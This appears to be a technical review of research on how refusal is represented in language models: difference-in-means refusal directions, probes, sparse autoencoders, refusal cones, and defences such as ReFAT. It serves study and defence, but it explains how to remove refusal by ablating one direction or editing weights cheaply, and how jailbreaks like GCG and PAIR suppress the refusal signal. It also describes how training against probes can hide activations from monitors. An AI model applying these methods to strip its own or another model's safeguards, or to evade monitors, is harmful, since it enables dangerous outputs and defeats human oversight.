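# Simple and high-dimensional safety constraints in language models: ease of monitoring and resistance to attack

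## What does it mean for a safety constraint inside a model to be simple?

A safety constraint in a language model is whatever inside the model makes it refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a bomb, while still answering harmless ones. Developers add these constraints through further training after the model has learned to predict text, and this training leaves a pattern in the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. In many models, a very small classifier can detect a harmful request from this pattern, which helps anyone who wants to monitor the model. It may also help an attacker who has access to the same numbers, because a pattern that is easy to find may be easy to delete. A pattern spread across thousands of numbers might be harder to delete, but for the same reason the classifier might fail to detect it. Whether developers face this tradeoff depends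 a good deal on what "simple" means. The word has at least three meanings, and in practice a constraint can be simple in one sense but not in another.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer adds its output to this running list, called the residual stream, so later layers can still use what an early layer wrote unless a layer in between cancels it.

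An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. The projection of an activation h on a direction r is the dot product h·r, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far the activation extends along r, and so how strongly whatever r represents is present. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine close to 0.

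The usual way to find a direction that represents a concept is to subtract one group of prompts' average activation from another's. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each group's activations at a given layer and token position, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get the difference-in-means direction. They did this for every layer and each token position after the instruction, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Removing this refusal direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even a question about the benefits of yoga. One direction was enough in each of the 13 open models they tried.

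Removing a direction takes one line of arithmetic. Directional ablation replaces each activation h with

h − (h·r)r

which subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write the direction back. They also showed that an attacker can get the same effect permanently by editing the weights, so that no part of the model ever writes along r in the first place. People who do this to open models call it abliteration. It needs no further training of the model and no examples of harmful answers.

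### Probes, with a worked example

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates plus a constant, score = w·h + b, and raises a flag if the score exceeds a threshold. The weights w are learned from labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read a middle layer of Google's model. Probes are attractive mostly because they are inexpensive to run. The model has already computed the activations to produce its answer, so the probe only has to compute the weighted sum, whereas using a second language model to read every conversation could double the cost. Google has since put probes into its deployed product.

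In a toy model whose activations have three numbers, a harmful request produces h = (4, 2, 3). A harm probe with weights w = (0.5, 0, 1) and constant b = −3 flags any request that scores above 0. This request's score is w · h + b = 2 + 0 + 3 − 3 = 2, so the probe flags it.

Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection h·r is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. An attacker who ablates r subtracts 4r = (2.4, 3.2, 0) and leaves (1.6, −1.2, 3). The projection of this new activation on r is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so anything the model stored along r is gone. But the probe's score on it is 0.8 + 0 + 3 − 3 = 0.8, which is lower than before but still above the threshold.

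The drop of 1.2 equals (h·r)(w·r), here 4 × 0.3. The drop would be the probe's entire signal if the probe pointed exactly along r, and zero if it were at right angles to r. Much of the dispute about the trade-off is about how large w·r is in real models.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUC, which Google's teaching page *Classification* defines as the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes probes easier to compare but also makes them look a little better than they are in practice. For example, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests produces about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request.

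The difference-in-means direction can serve as a probe, but not always a good one, because it connects two averages and ignores how widely the activations scatter around them. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by three units on a coordinate that varies by ten units from prompt to prompt, and by one unit on a coordinate that hardly varies. The second coordinate is a much better detector, but the difference in means gives most of its weight to the first. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the scatter and gives the best linear separator. An attacker who uses averages and a defender who fits a probe that accounts for scatter may therefore find different directions.

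Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that when activations have more dimensions than there are examples, some direction will separate any batch perfectly. A probe's score on its training prompts therefore means very little, and the probe has to be tested on new prompts.

A single linear test may also be too coarse to separate safe activations from unsafe ones. A polytope monitor runs several linear tests and flags an activation if any of them fires, so the region it treats as safe is bounded by several flat sides.

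### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which finds features that someone has already labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to list the features in an activation without labels. It is based on the premise of superposition, which is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions must therefore overlap, and no single coordinate means much by itself.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ sets weak entries to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of too many features. He and colleagues trained dictionaries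 of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for one small model. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) represents an activation of 2,048 numbers with 50 of its 32,768 features. A researcher can look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "apology" or "chemical names".

### Readable, controllable, describable

Based on these tools, a constraint can be simple in three senses. It is readable if a linear probe can detect the relevant property. It is controllable if a few directions can switch the behaviour. The smallest number of directions that can switch it reliably is the constraint's steering dimensionality. It is describable if a few SAE features account for it.

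A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does, so saying that a direction controls refusal needs a stricter definition than it usually gets. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) sets two conditions for this. Adding more of the direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing how it responds to harmless ones.

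The direction that detects a behaviour sometimes also controls it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied whether a small Google model wraps its data output in formatting marks. They found one direction that distinguishes the two styles and, when added, removes the marks every time. They then asked the same model about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe separated invented places from real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on, but the model still made up answers. Two directions that detect invented places, built by different methods, had cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 with the direction that makes the model decline, and steering along the difference-in-means detector made it decline *less* often. The steering result is better evidence than the cosines, because Galeone and colleagues found low cosines between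 separately built directions even for behaviours that steer well, and they warn against using cosines to predict whether steering will work.

There is a similar split between representing a request as harmful and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, compared activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Steering along the refusal direction made the model refuse, but it generally still answered "No" when asked whether the same request could cause harm.

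Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in the open model OLMo-3. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while a probe for moral content stayed at 100% accuracy. The drop is modest because the model refused only a quarter of the prompts to begin with, and moral content is broader than harm. Still, the result matches the toy example, where removing the switch leaves the reading intact.

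Readable and controllable directions can still overlap. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes restricted to the directions with the largest effect on later computation reached a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes. A defender can apparently monitor these directions with only a small loss of accuracy, though whether that is wise depends on who might be editing them.

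A constraint that can be controlled along a single direction may still take a long description. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, yet they worked as a single control, because pushing along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion. The SAE features underneath formed a shared core plus a long tail of specialised ones, which would be hard to describe briefly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that one feature among those that make up the refusal direction carries the causal effect, so the length of the description seems to vary with the model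 and the SAE dictionary.

A good label for a feature also doesn't guarantee that changing the feature will change the model's behavior. Galeone and colleagues found an SAE feature that fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times did not change how often the model declined. A property can also be readable without a good SAE description. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

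### Who pushes on the constraint

A user who writes adversarial prompts can change only the text, but every token shifts the activations. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts built to get past a model's refusals, suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact, which is the best case for a monitor. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that swapping or adding one token could rearrange the SAE features while the model's own activations barely moved, which is bad for a monitor that reads those features. The hardest case is an adaptive attack, whose author knows the defence and designs the prompt to beat it.

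An attacker who holds a model's weights has far more options than one who can only use it through a company's interface. Brugere and colleagues describe an attacker with unlimited offline computing, who estimates the refusal direction from prompts of their own choosing, picks the layer and strength of the edit, and keeps the best result. Even an accurate monitor is close to useless against this attacker, who can choose not to run it. An open model therefore needs a constraint that resists removal. For a model behind a company's interface, ease of monitoring matters much more than resistance to removal, because users cannot ablate anything and the company decides what to monitor. The trade-off is hardest for a developer who wants to use one model in both settings, or who hosts a model and worries that someone will steal it.

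Training can also weaken a constraint or its monitor without an attacker. Suppose a developer penalises the model whenever a probe detects harmful content. Training will tend to find the easiest way to lower the probe's score, which may be to move the activations away from the direction the probe measures without changing the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this result when the probe stayed fixed, and a much better one when the researchers kept refitting it.

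### The suspected trade-off as two claims

Subtracting one average activation from another gives a direction that a defender can monitor and an attacker can delete. If this holds for safety constraints in general, making a constraint harder for attackers to find also makes it harder for defenders to monitor. This reasoning combines two claims, that simple constraints are easier to monitor and that they are easier to attack, and either could be false even if the other is true.

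One claim is that simple constraints are easier to remove. If "simple" means controllable, this is nearly true by definition for an attacker who ablates directions, because a steering dimensionality of one means that ablating a single direction is enough, provided the attacker can find it. The claim is empirical when it covers other attacks, such as adversarial prompts, or other senses of "simple". A fair test would take models that refuse equally often, measure how readable, controllable and describable the constraint is in each, and compare the effort needed to break the constraints and the resulting damage to the models' other abilities. If readable constraints were no easier to break by these measures than unreadable ones, developers would have no reason to avoid readability.

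The other claim is that constraints which are hard to remove are harder to monitor. Monitorability is how well one can detect a property of the model's processing from its activations. To test the claim, one can harden a model, confirm that the attacks now fail, train a fresh probe, and compare its AUC on new prompts with that of a probe on the original model. The claim is plausible if hardening moves the constraint into a curved or conditional arrangement that no weighted sum can detect. But the monitor has an advantage, because a probe needs only one direction that works, while an attacker who deletes directions has to find every one that the behaviour can fall back on. In the experiment with invented places, the two detecting directions each separated the classes almost perfectly, though their cosine with each other was only 0.11. If harm signals are that redundant, spreading a constraint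 out could make attacks much harder with little effect on monitoring.

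## How many dimensions does refusal occupy?

Most work on this question responds to a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, who reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. When the researchers ablated each model's direction, the models refused far fewer of these requests and wrote unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too.

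The edit did little other damage. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest edited model in each family scored within two points of the original. Scores on a fourth test, which measures truthfulness, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. The computing needed to edit a 70-billion-parameter model this way cost less than five dollars.

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of them. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with only 23%. The system prompt made hardly any difference for Qwen 7B. The lower rate for Llama-2 does little to help a defender, because an attacker who holds the weights can delete the system prompt. But it does suggest that a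 model instructed to refuse may rely on something that the direction misses, although Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt did not fully explain the gap between the two families.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes itself as closer to an "existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such directions. It shows that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in these models, but leaves open whether other directions would work as well. It is also unclear what the direction represents, since "harm" or "danger" might describe it as well as "refusal" does.

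### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They froze the model, started from a random direction, and adjusted it until ablating it produced answers to harmful requests and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. They also penalized any change the ablation made to the model's answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions worked about as well for ablation attacks as the difference-in-means direction that Arditi and colleagues found, and lowered the model's score on the truthfulness test by about 40% less.

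The same search can look for a whole region of directions. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, and form every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations make up a cone. It is a concept cone for refusal if every direction inside it meets both of Wollschläger and colleagues' conditions for control, the one for adding and the one for ablating. The λs cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal direction pushes the model towards compliance.

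Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from each cone and tried each as an attack. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. They suggest this is because larger models have longer activations (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves room for more directions that work.

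A single mechanism can produce a cone, so a five-dimensional cone does not necessarily reflect five mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever one weighted sum, w·h, exceeds a threshold. Let w have length one and lie midway between b₁ and b₂, and let a harmful request produce the activation h = 10w, which scores 10. Ablating b₁ lowers the score by (h·b₁)(w·b₁) = 7.07 × 0.707 = 5, which may well be enough to stop the refusal. Ablating b₂, or any direction between the two, lowers the score by at least as much. If w is instead spread evenly over five directions, ablating one of them removes only a fifth of the score, and the attack fails unless the request was already close to the threshold.

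Real networks have dozens of layers and are much more complicated than this, but the toy model reproduces the observed pattern that the edges of a cone weaken as it gains dimensions. The size of a cone may therefore be a better measure of how imprecise an attack can be and still succeed than of how many separate mechanisms a language model has.

### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

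If two directions r and v are orthogonal, ablating v doesn't change the projection onto r at the point of ablation. That projection can still change in later layers, because they compute from the ablated activations.

For example, suppose an activation is (2, 3), with r as the first coordinate and v as the second, and the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. Without any edit, the activation becomes (3.5, 3). If an attacker ablates v before that layer, the activation becomes (2, 0), and the layer leaves it unchanged. Ablating v doesn't immediately change the projection on r, but after the next layer that projection is 2 instead of 3.5.

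Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction made the activations in later layers align less with the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. They penalised departures from this criterion during the search and found several refusal directions that barely affected the difference-in-means direction or one another. Ablating any one of them worked much better than ablating a random direction, though those found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together worked better, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means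 directions from different layers brought no such gain. An attacker can also target these directions through text. Suffixes that the researchers optimised partly to suppress the first independent direction got past refusal on 36% of harmful prompts, about the same rate as ablating that direction.

This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but the search favoured directions that reproduce a known effect. The researchers trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. The penalty also applied only at the last token of harmful prompts, and a cosine can stay constant while other things change.

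Ablating a single direction often breaks refusal, which suggests that the mechanisms, even if separate, are not backups for one another. If any one of them were enough, the model would still refuse after losing another. The directions seem instead to contribute to a total, most of which the model needs in order to refuse. Extra dimensions of this kind give an attacker more directions to ablate.

### What safety training adds

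The experiments so far contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead compared a model with itself before and after extra safety training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests disguised by known jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its responses from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a matrix W and an offset b so that, for each old activation x, Wx + b matches the new activation as accurately as possible. Subtracting the identity matrix from W leaves the change that training made. Singular value decomposition breaks that change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by size.

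After the model was trained on example refusals, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for the change peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one at the end of the network. The direction that accounted for the most change predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals that training had added.

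To interpret the smaller directions, Pan and colleagues traced each one to the words in the prompt that contributed most to it. One direction at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and it weakened the main refusal direction in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and slightly strengthened the main direction. A further direction responded to prompts that set up an imaginary scenario and tell the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help", a pattern typical of PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Removing this direction left the model unable to refuse PAIR prompts but did not affect its other refusals.

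In this account, one main direction determines whether the model refuses, and smaller directions feed into it by responding to particular kinds of prompt. Suppressing most of the smaller directions lowered refusals even when the researchers left the main one alone. They then based an attack on this idea, using another model to rewrite harmful prompts without the words that had contributed most to refusal. After safety training on 160 examples of each attack, the rewritten prompts still succeeded 30% of the time, while the success rates of the four other jailbreaks had fallen to 5% or less. The training had partly taught the model to recognise the wording of jailbreaks rather than to refuse harm.

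This method can only detect what the training changed. The starting model was a chat model that refused plainly harmful requests, and any direction it already used well would not show up. Pan and colleagues therefore counted only the dimensions changed by one additional round of training, and refusal as a whole may occupy more.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

The eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed typically have cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Each came from a few dozen prompts, so sampling noise could explain the differences. To check this, the researchers recomputed the directions from fresh random samples. Two directions for the same category had an average cosine of 0.97 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

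The directions fall into two groups. One covers requests that break a content policy, and the other covers requests the model cannot sensibly answer, such as those that are incomplete or assume it has a body. In the first group, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes have a cosine similarity of 0.92. Similarity between the groups can be much lower, with a cosine of only 0.13 between the directions for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests.

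Joad and colleagues nevertheless found that all eleven directions work as one control when added. Their main comparison is weak evidence for this because it adds the directions at very high strengths. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma 2 9B refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, and any two directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Their results at lower strengths are more informative. Adding the crime direction at strength 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed strength 60 to produce similar rates, 100% and 66%. The directions therefore need different strengths to make the model refuse harmful prompts, but they cause it to wrongly refuse about the same share of harmless ones.

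The directions also produce different reasons for refusing. Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal under the direction for requests that treat it as a person. It cited harm, ethics or the law in 88% of refusals under the crime direction, and called the request unclear in 76% of refusals under the direction for incomplete requests. The pattern was less clear in Llama 3 8B.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the effect on wording more closely. They asked Gemma questions about its system prompt that it already declined to answer, and added a harmful-content direction to its activations. The model still refused most of them, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. Random directions of the same size left the rate at about one or two.

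They also found that editing SAE features can affect one kind of refusal at a time. Ablating 250 features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of system-prompt questions at 100%. Ablating 250 features linked to questions about the model itself cut refusals of system-prompt questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. These figures are rough because each comes from only ten to twenty prompts. When the model stopped refusing system-prompt questions, it often evaded them instead of answering.

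### Adding and removing are different tests

A direction that reliably causes refusal when added may do little to remove refusal when ablated. Joad and colleagues ablated each category's direction in Gemma and tested the model on 227 harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests that it normally refused. Ablating the most effective of the eleven directions stopped the model from refusing 14% of the requests, and for most directions the figure was below 2%. The hate-speech direction was among the failures, although adding it had made the same model refuse everything.

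They report that a direction built from a mixture of all eleven categories works much better, getting three models to answer between 70% and 87% of previously refused requests. They take this as evidence of a shared core. But in their breakdown by how each direction was built, even mixtures of categories did less well, getting answers to an average of 46% of refused requests in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen 7B. The Qwen result ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts were randomly drawn. In the same breakdown, the 87% for Qwen comes from a direction built from one curated dataset, and the best results in Gemma come from short questions that the model had refused bluntly.

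So the choice of prompts seems to matter at least as much as the variety of categories. This makes it hard to count dimensions by ablation. If refusal survives the removal of one direction, it might be spread over several, or the researcher might have estimated that direction badly. An attacker has the same problem but can keep trying different methods until one works.

The choice of prompts does not explain everything. Ablating a safety direction that did work in Gemma reduced refusals of requests for hate speech and help with crimes to zero, but the model still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. Those refusals evidently also depend on something other than that direction.

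### Why different directions have the same effect

Adding any of the eleven directions has a similar effect even though they point different ways, possibly because they share SAE features. For each category, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten SAE features most closely associated with refusal. Adding this average raised refusals in much the same way as adding the original direction, while random sets of ten features had a weak and erratic effect. Category directions rebuilt from refusal features alone had cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals.

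For each category, they also listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, most associated with refusal. Almost 900 features appeared on all eleven lists. This probably overstates how much the categories share. Khindkar and Povarova, who used an SAE of the same size on the same model, report an average of about 91 active features at a time, which means that many of the 1,000 features on each list can have only a weak connection to refusal. The experiment with ten features is better evidence of a shared core, but it does not show that those features can be monitored reliably, because small changes to a prompt can disturb them.

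In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how an added direction affects the output of two small models. They compared the difference-in-means direction with two others they had trained by different methods. The cosines between the three ranged from 0.10 to 0.42. For each direction, they searched for the smallest set of connections between the model's components that carried at least 85% of its effect on the output, and found that about a tenth of the connections was enough. The sets for different directions overlapped by roughly 90%, and a set found with one direction also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect.

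The directions found by different methods also share some of the coordinates that matter. Cheng and colleagues could set at least 85% of a direction's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and the remaining coordinates overlapped between methods far more than expected by chance. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference-in-means direction lost about 5% of its success on one set of harmful prompts when only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates were kept.

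This would explain how two directions can have a cosine near zero and still have the same effect. Most of each direction has little effect on later layers, and the small part that does affect them is similar in both. But Cheng and colleagues did not test the representationally independent directions. If those also feed into the same connections, the case for several separate mechanisms is much weaker.

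### How many directions does control require?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tried to measure refusal's dimensionality directly. They extracted sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions, then either added a weighted combination of the directions in a set or ablated the whole subspace they span. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions, t, up to which control improves and beyond which it levels off. This must hold for both adding and ablating. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, because otherwise a model that produced gibberish would count as having stopped refusing.

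They tested two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One was ordinary safety refusal, for which they derived directions from 200 contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts. A single direction was enough in both models, whether they added or ablated it, and further directions helped little. Qwen's answers started to become incoherent when they ablated three or more.

On Llama, principal component analysis, one of their three extraction methods, failed even at this. It may have failed because it subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before it looks for directions. That average difference is the difference-in-means direction, the most useful candidate.

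The other kind was refusal on instruction. The researchers told the model to refuse every request, then asked it something harmless, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions did not give reliable control. Ablating them had little effect on Llama's refusals, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also ruined the text. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop these refusals either. Perhaps a model told to refuse relies mostly on the mechanisms it uses to follow instructions, and little on those that respond to harm. That would also fit the puzzling result with Llama-2's system prompt, though nobody has tested the connection.

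The evidence for one dimension is much stronger than the evidence for more than five. Finding a single direction that works proves that one is enough, but proving that five are too few would require ruling out every possible set of five, and Wang and colleagues tried three ways of constructing them. They also extracted the safety directions from the ends of prompts, before the model had answered, but extracted the directions for refusal on instruction from the ends of complete responses, after it had refused. The latter may therefore represent having refused more than deciding to refuse. The results show only that five directions extracted in this way do not control refusal on instruction in two fairly small models.

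### What the counts have in common and what remains in dispute

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things, and the three results can all be true of the same model. Joad and colleagues found many directions that distinguish one kind of refusal from another. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that can each control refusal alone, plus all the combinations inside a cone. Wang and colleagues found that controlling safety refusal requires only one direction.

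For an ordinary chat model, this combination helps both the monitor and the attacker. The monitor can read many directions, while an attacker with the weights needs to ablate only one good direction. A defence that spreads refusal out would have to raise the number of directions that an attacker must remove together. Finding more directions that each work alone does not show that it has done so.

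It is still unclear whether the independent directions belong to separate mechanisms. The joint ablations by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that they do, but Cheng and colleagues found shared connections, which suggest a common mechanism. Tracing the connections that the independent directions use would do much to settle the question. Some of these directions may also not concern refusal. Most of them come from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, which mixes recognising harm with deciding to refuse, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models represent the two separately.

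A direction that accounts for refusals of ordinary text may also fail on unusual text. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports that in some rewritten scripts, such as English with digits in place of letters, the direction from the normal script does not account for refusals, even when the model reads the text well.

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. If cones keep gaining dimensions as models get larger, the largest current models may have many more refusal directions than have been found so far. That wouldn't necessarily make them harder to attack, since removing one direction from the 72-billion-parameter model in the 2024 experiments still eliminated most of its refusals.

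## Does a simple linear form make a constraint easier to attack?

An attacker who has the weights of an ordinary chat model can usually stop it from refusing by ablating one direction. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests is a weakness only if the model also uses it to decide what to do. If it does, the linear form may make the constraint easier to attack, since a model that distinguished these requests in a more complex, nonlinear way might have no single direction to ablate.

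### From a clean separation to an attack

The argument that linearity makes a constraint vulnerable has three steps. Harmful and harmless prompts produce activations with different averages. An attacker can estimate the direction of this difference by subtracting one average from the other over a set of example prompts. Ablating that direction then removes most of the difference.

A rough calculation gives the number of examples the attacker needs. Suppose the two averages lie a distance Δ apart, and activations scatter around them by σ in each of D coordinates. If the attacker averages n prompts of each kind, the estimated difference has an expected squared error of 2Dσ²/n. Ablating it removes about this share of the gap:

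Δ² / (Δ² + 2Dσ²/n)

With D = 4,096, σ = 1 and Δ = 8, an attacker with 128 prompts of each kind removes half of the gap, and one with 512 removes four fifths. If the gap were twice as wide, 128 prompts would remove four fifths. A wider gap therefore helps an attacker, and it helps a defender fitting a probe for the same reason. These figures are only illustrative, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but small numbers of prompts do work in practice. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each kind.

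The third step is the weakest. Closing the gap stops refusals only if later layers rely on the gap. The experiment with invented places showed that a property can be read from a direction that does not control the behaviour.

When a constraint relies on one direction, people can damage it by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, using directions not built to affect refusal. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%. In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's direction and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering helped a simple jailbreak. Removing the part of each trait's direction that lay along the refusal direction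 reduced the effect on safety.

### Prompt attacks weaken the same signal

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt attacks act on the same direction that ablation removes. A linear constraint can therefore be a problem even for hosted models, whose users cannot ablate anything. The paper tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works, and the fourth attack uses a fixed set of templates written by people.

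For each attack, researchers averaged the change in activations between the original request and the rewritten one, using only the prompts that succeeded. In all three models, this average change pointed partly against the refusal direction at every layer except the earliest, and the match was much closer than with a random direction.

To test whether the shift contributed to the attacks' success, they reran the successful attack prompts but reset the activation's projection on the refusal direction to its average value for the original, undisguised requests. All four attacks became much less effective. Yu and colleagues also report that the edit hardly changed scores on two general benchmarks, which suggests that it doesn't make a model refuse everything, as adding the refusal direction can. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, Llama 3's score fell from 7.24 to 7.07.

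They also argue that ablating the refusal direction is close to the most damaging edit possible. Their evidence is that directions from the last few layers ranked near the top when each was compared with 99 random directions of the same length. This is a weak test because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses. A direction found by gradient search would be a better comparison.

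The experiments show that prompt attacks work at least partly by lowering the refusal signal, but not that the signal's simplicity helps the attacker. Any jailbreak has to weaken whatever makes the model refuse, and if a model used a non-linear signal, a successful attack would presumably weaken that instead. To find out whether linearity matters, researchers would have to make the signal less linear and see whether attacks get harder.

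### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Yu and colleagues' defence, ReFAT, makes a model practise refusing while the refusal direction is missing. Half of the time that the model sees a harmful request in training, the researchers ablate the direction in roughly the last three quarters of its layers and still train it to refuse. The other half of the time, they leave the activations alone. The model also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. With p = 0.5, the training loss is the average of

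−p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction ablated)
− (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request)
− log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the training method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This takes about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary training and no extra backward passes. An older method that trains against new GCG attacks needs more than 2,500 forward passes per step.

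ReFAT made ablation far less effective. Ablating the direction led Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers to 53% of requests before ReFAT and 10% after. The rate fell from 86% to 21% for Mistral and from 93% to 19% for Gemma. Ordinary refusal training on the same examples left Llama 3's rate at 51%, so the gain came from training with the direction removed. After ReFAT, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than a point, and the model still answered 98% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

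ReFAT also made prompt attacks less successful. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 27% to 13%, and PAIR's from 30% to 12%. Two rival methods, which train against perturbations found by gradient descent, did slightly better than ReFAT against GCG but much worse against ablation. Some GCG prompts still succeeded by making the model answer in Italian or slangy English. Yu and colleagues suggest this was because they computed the direction from plain English requests.

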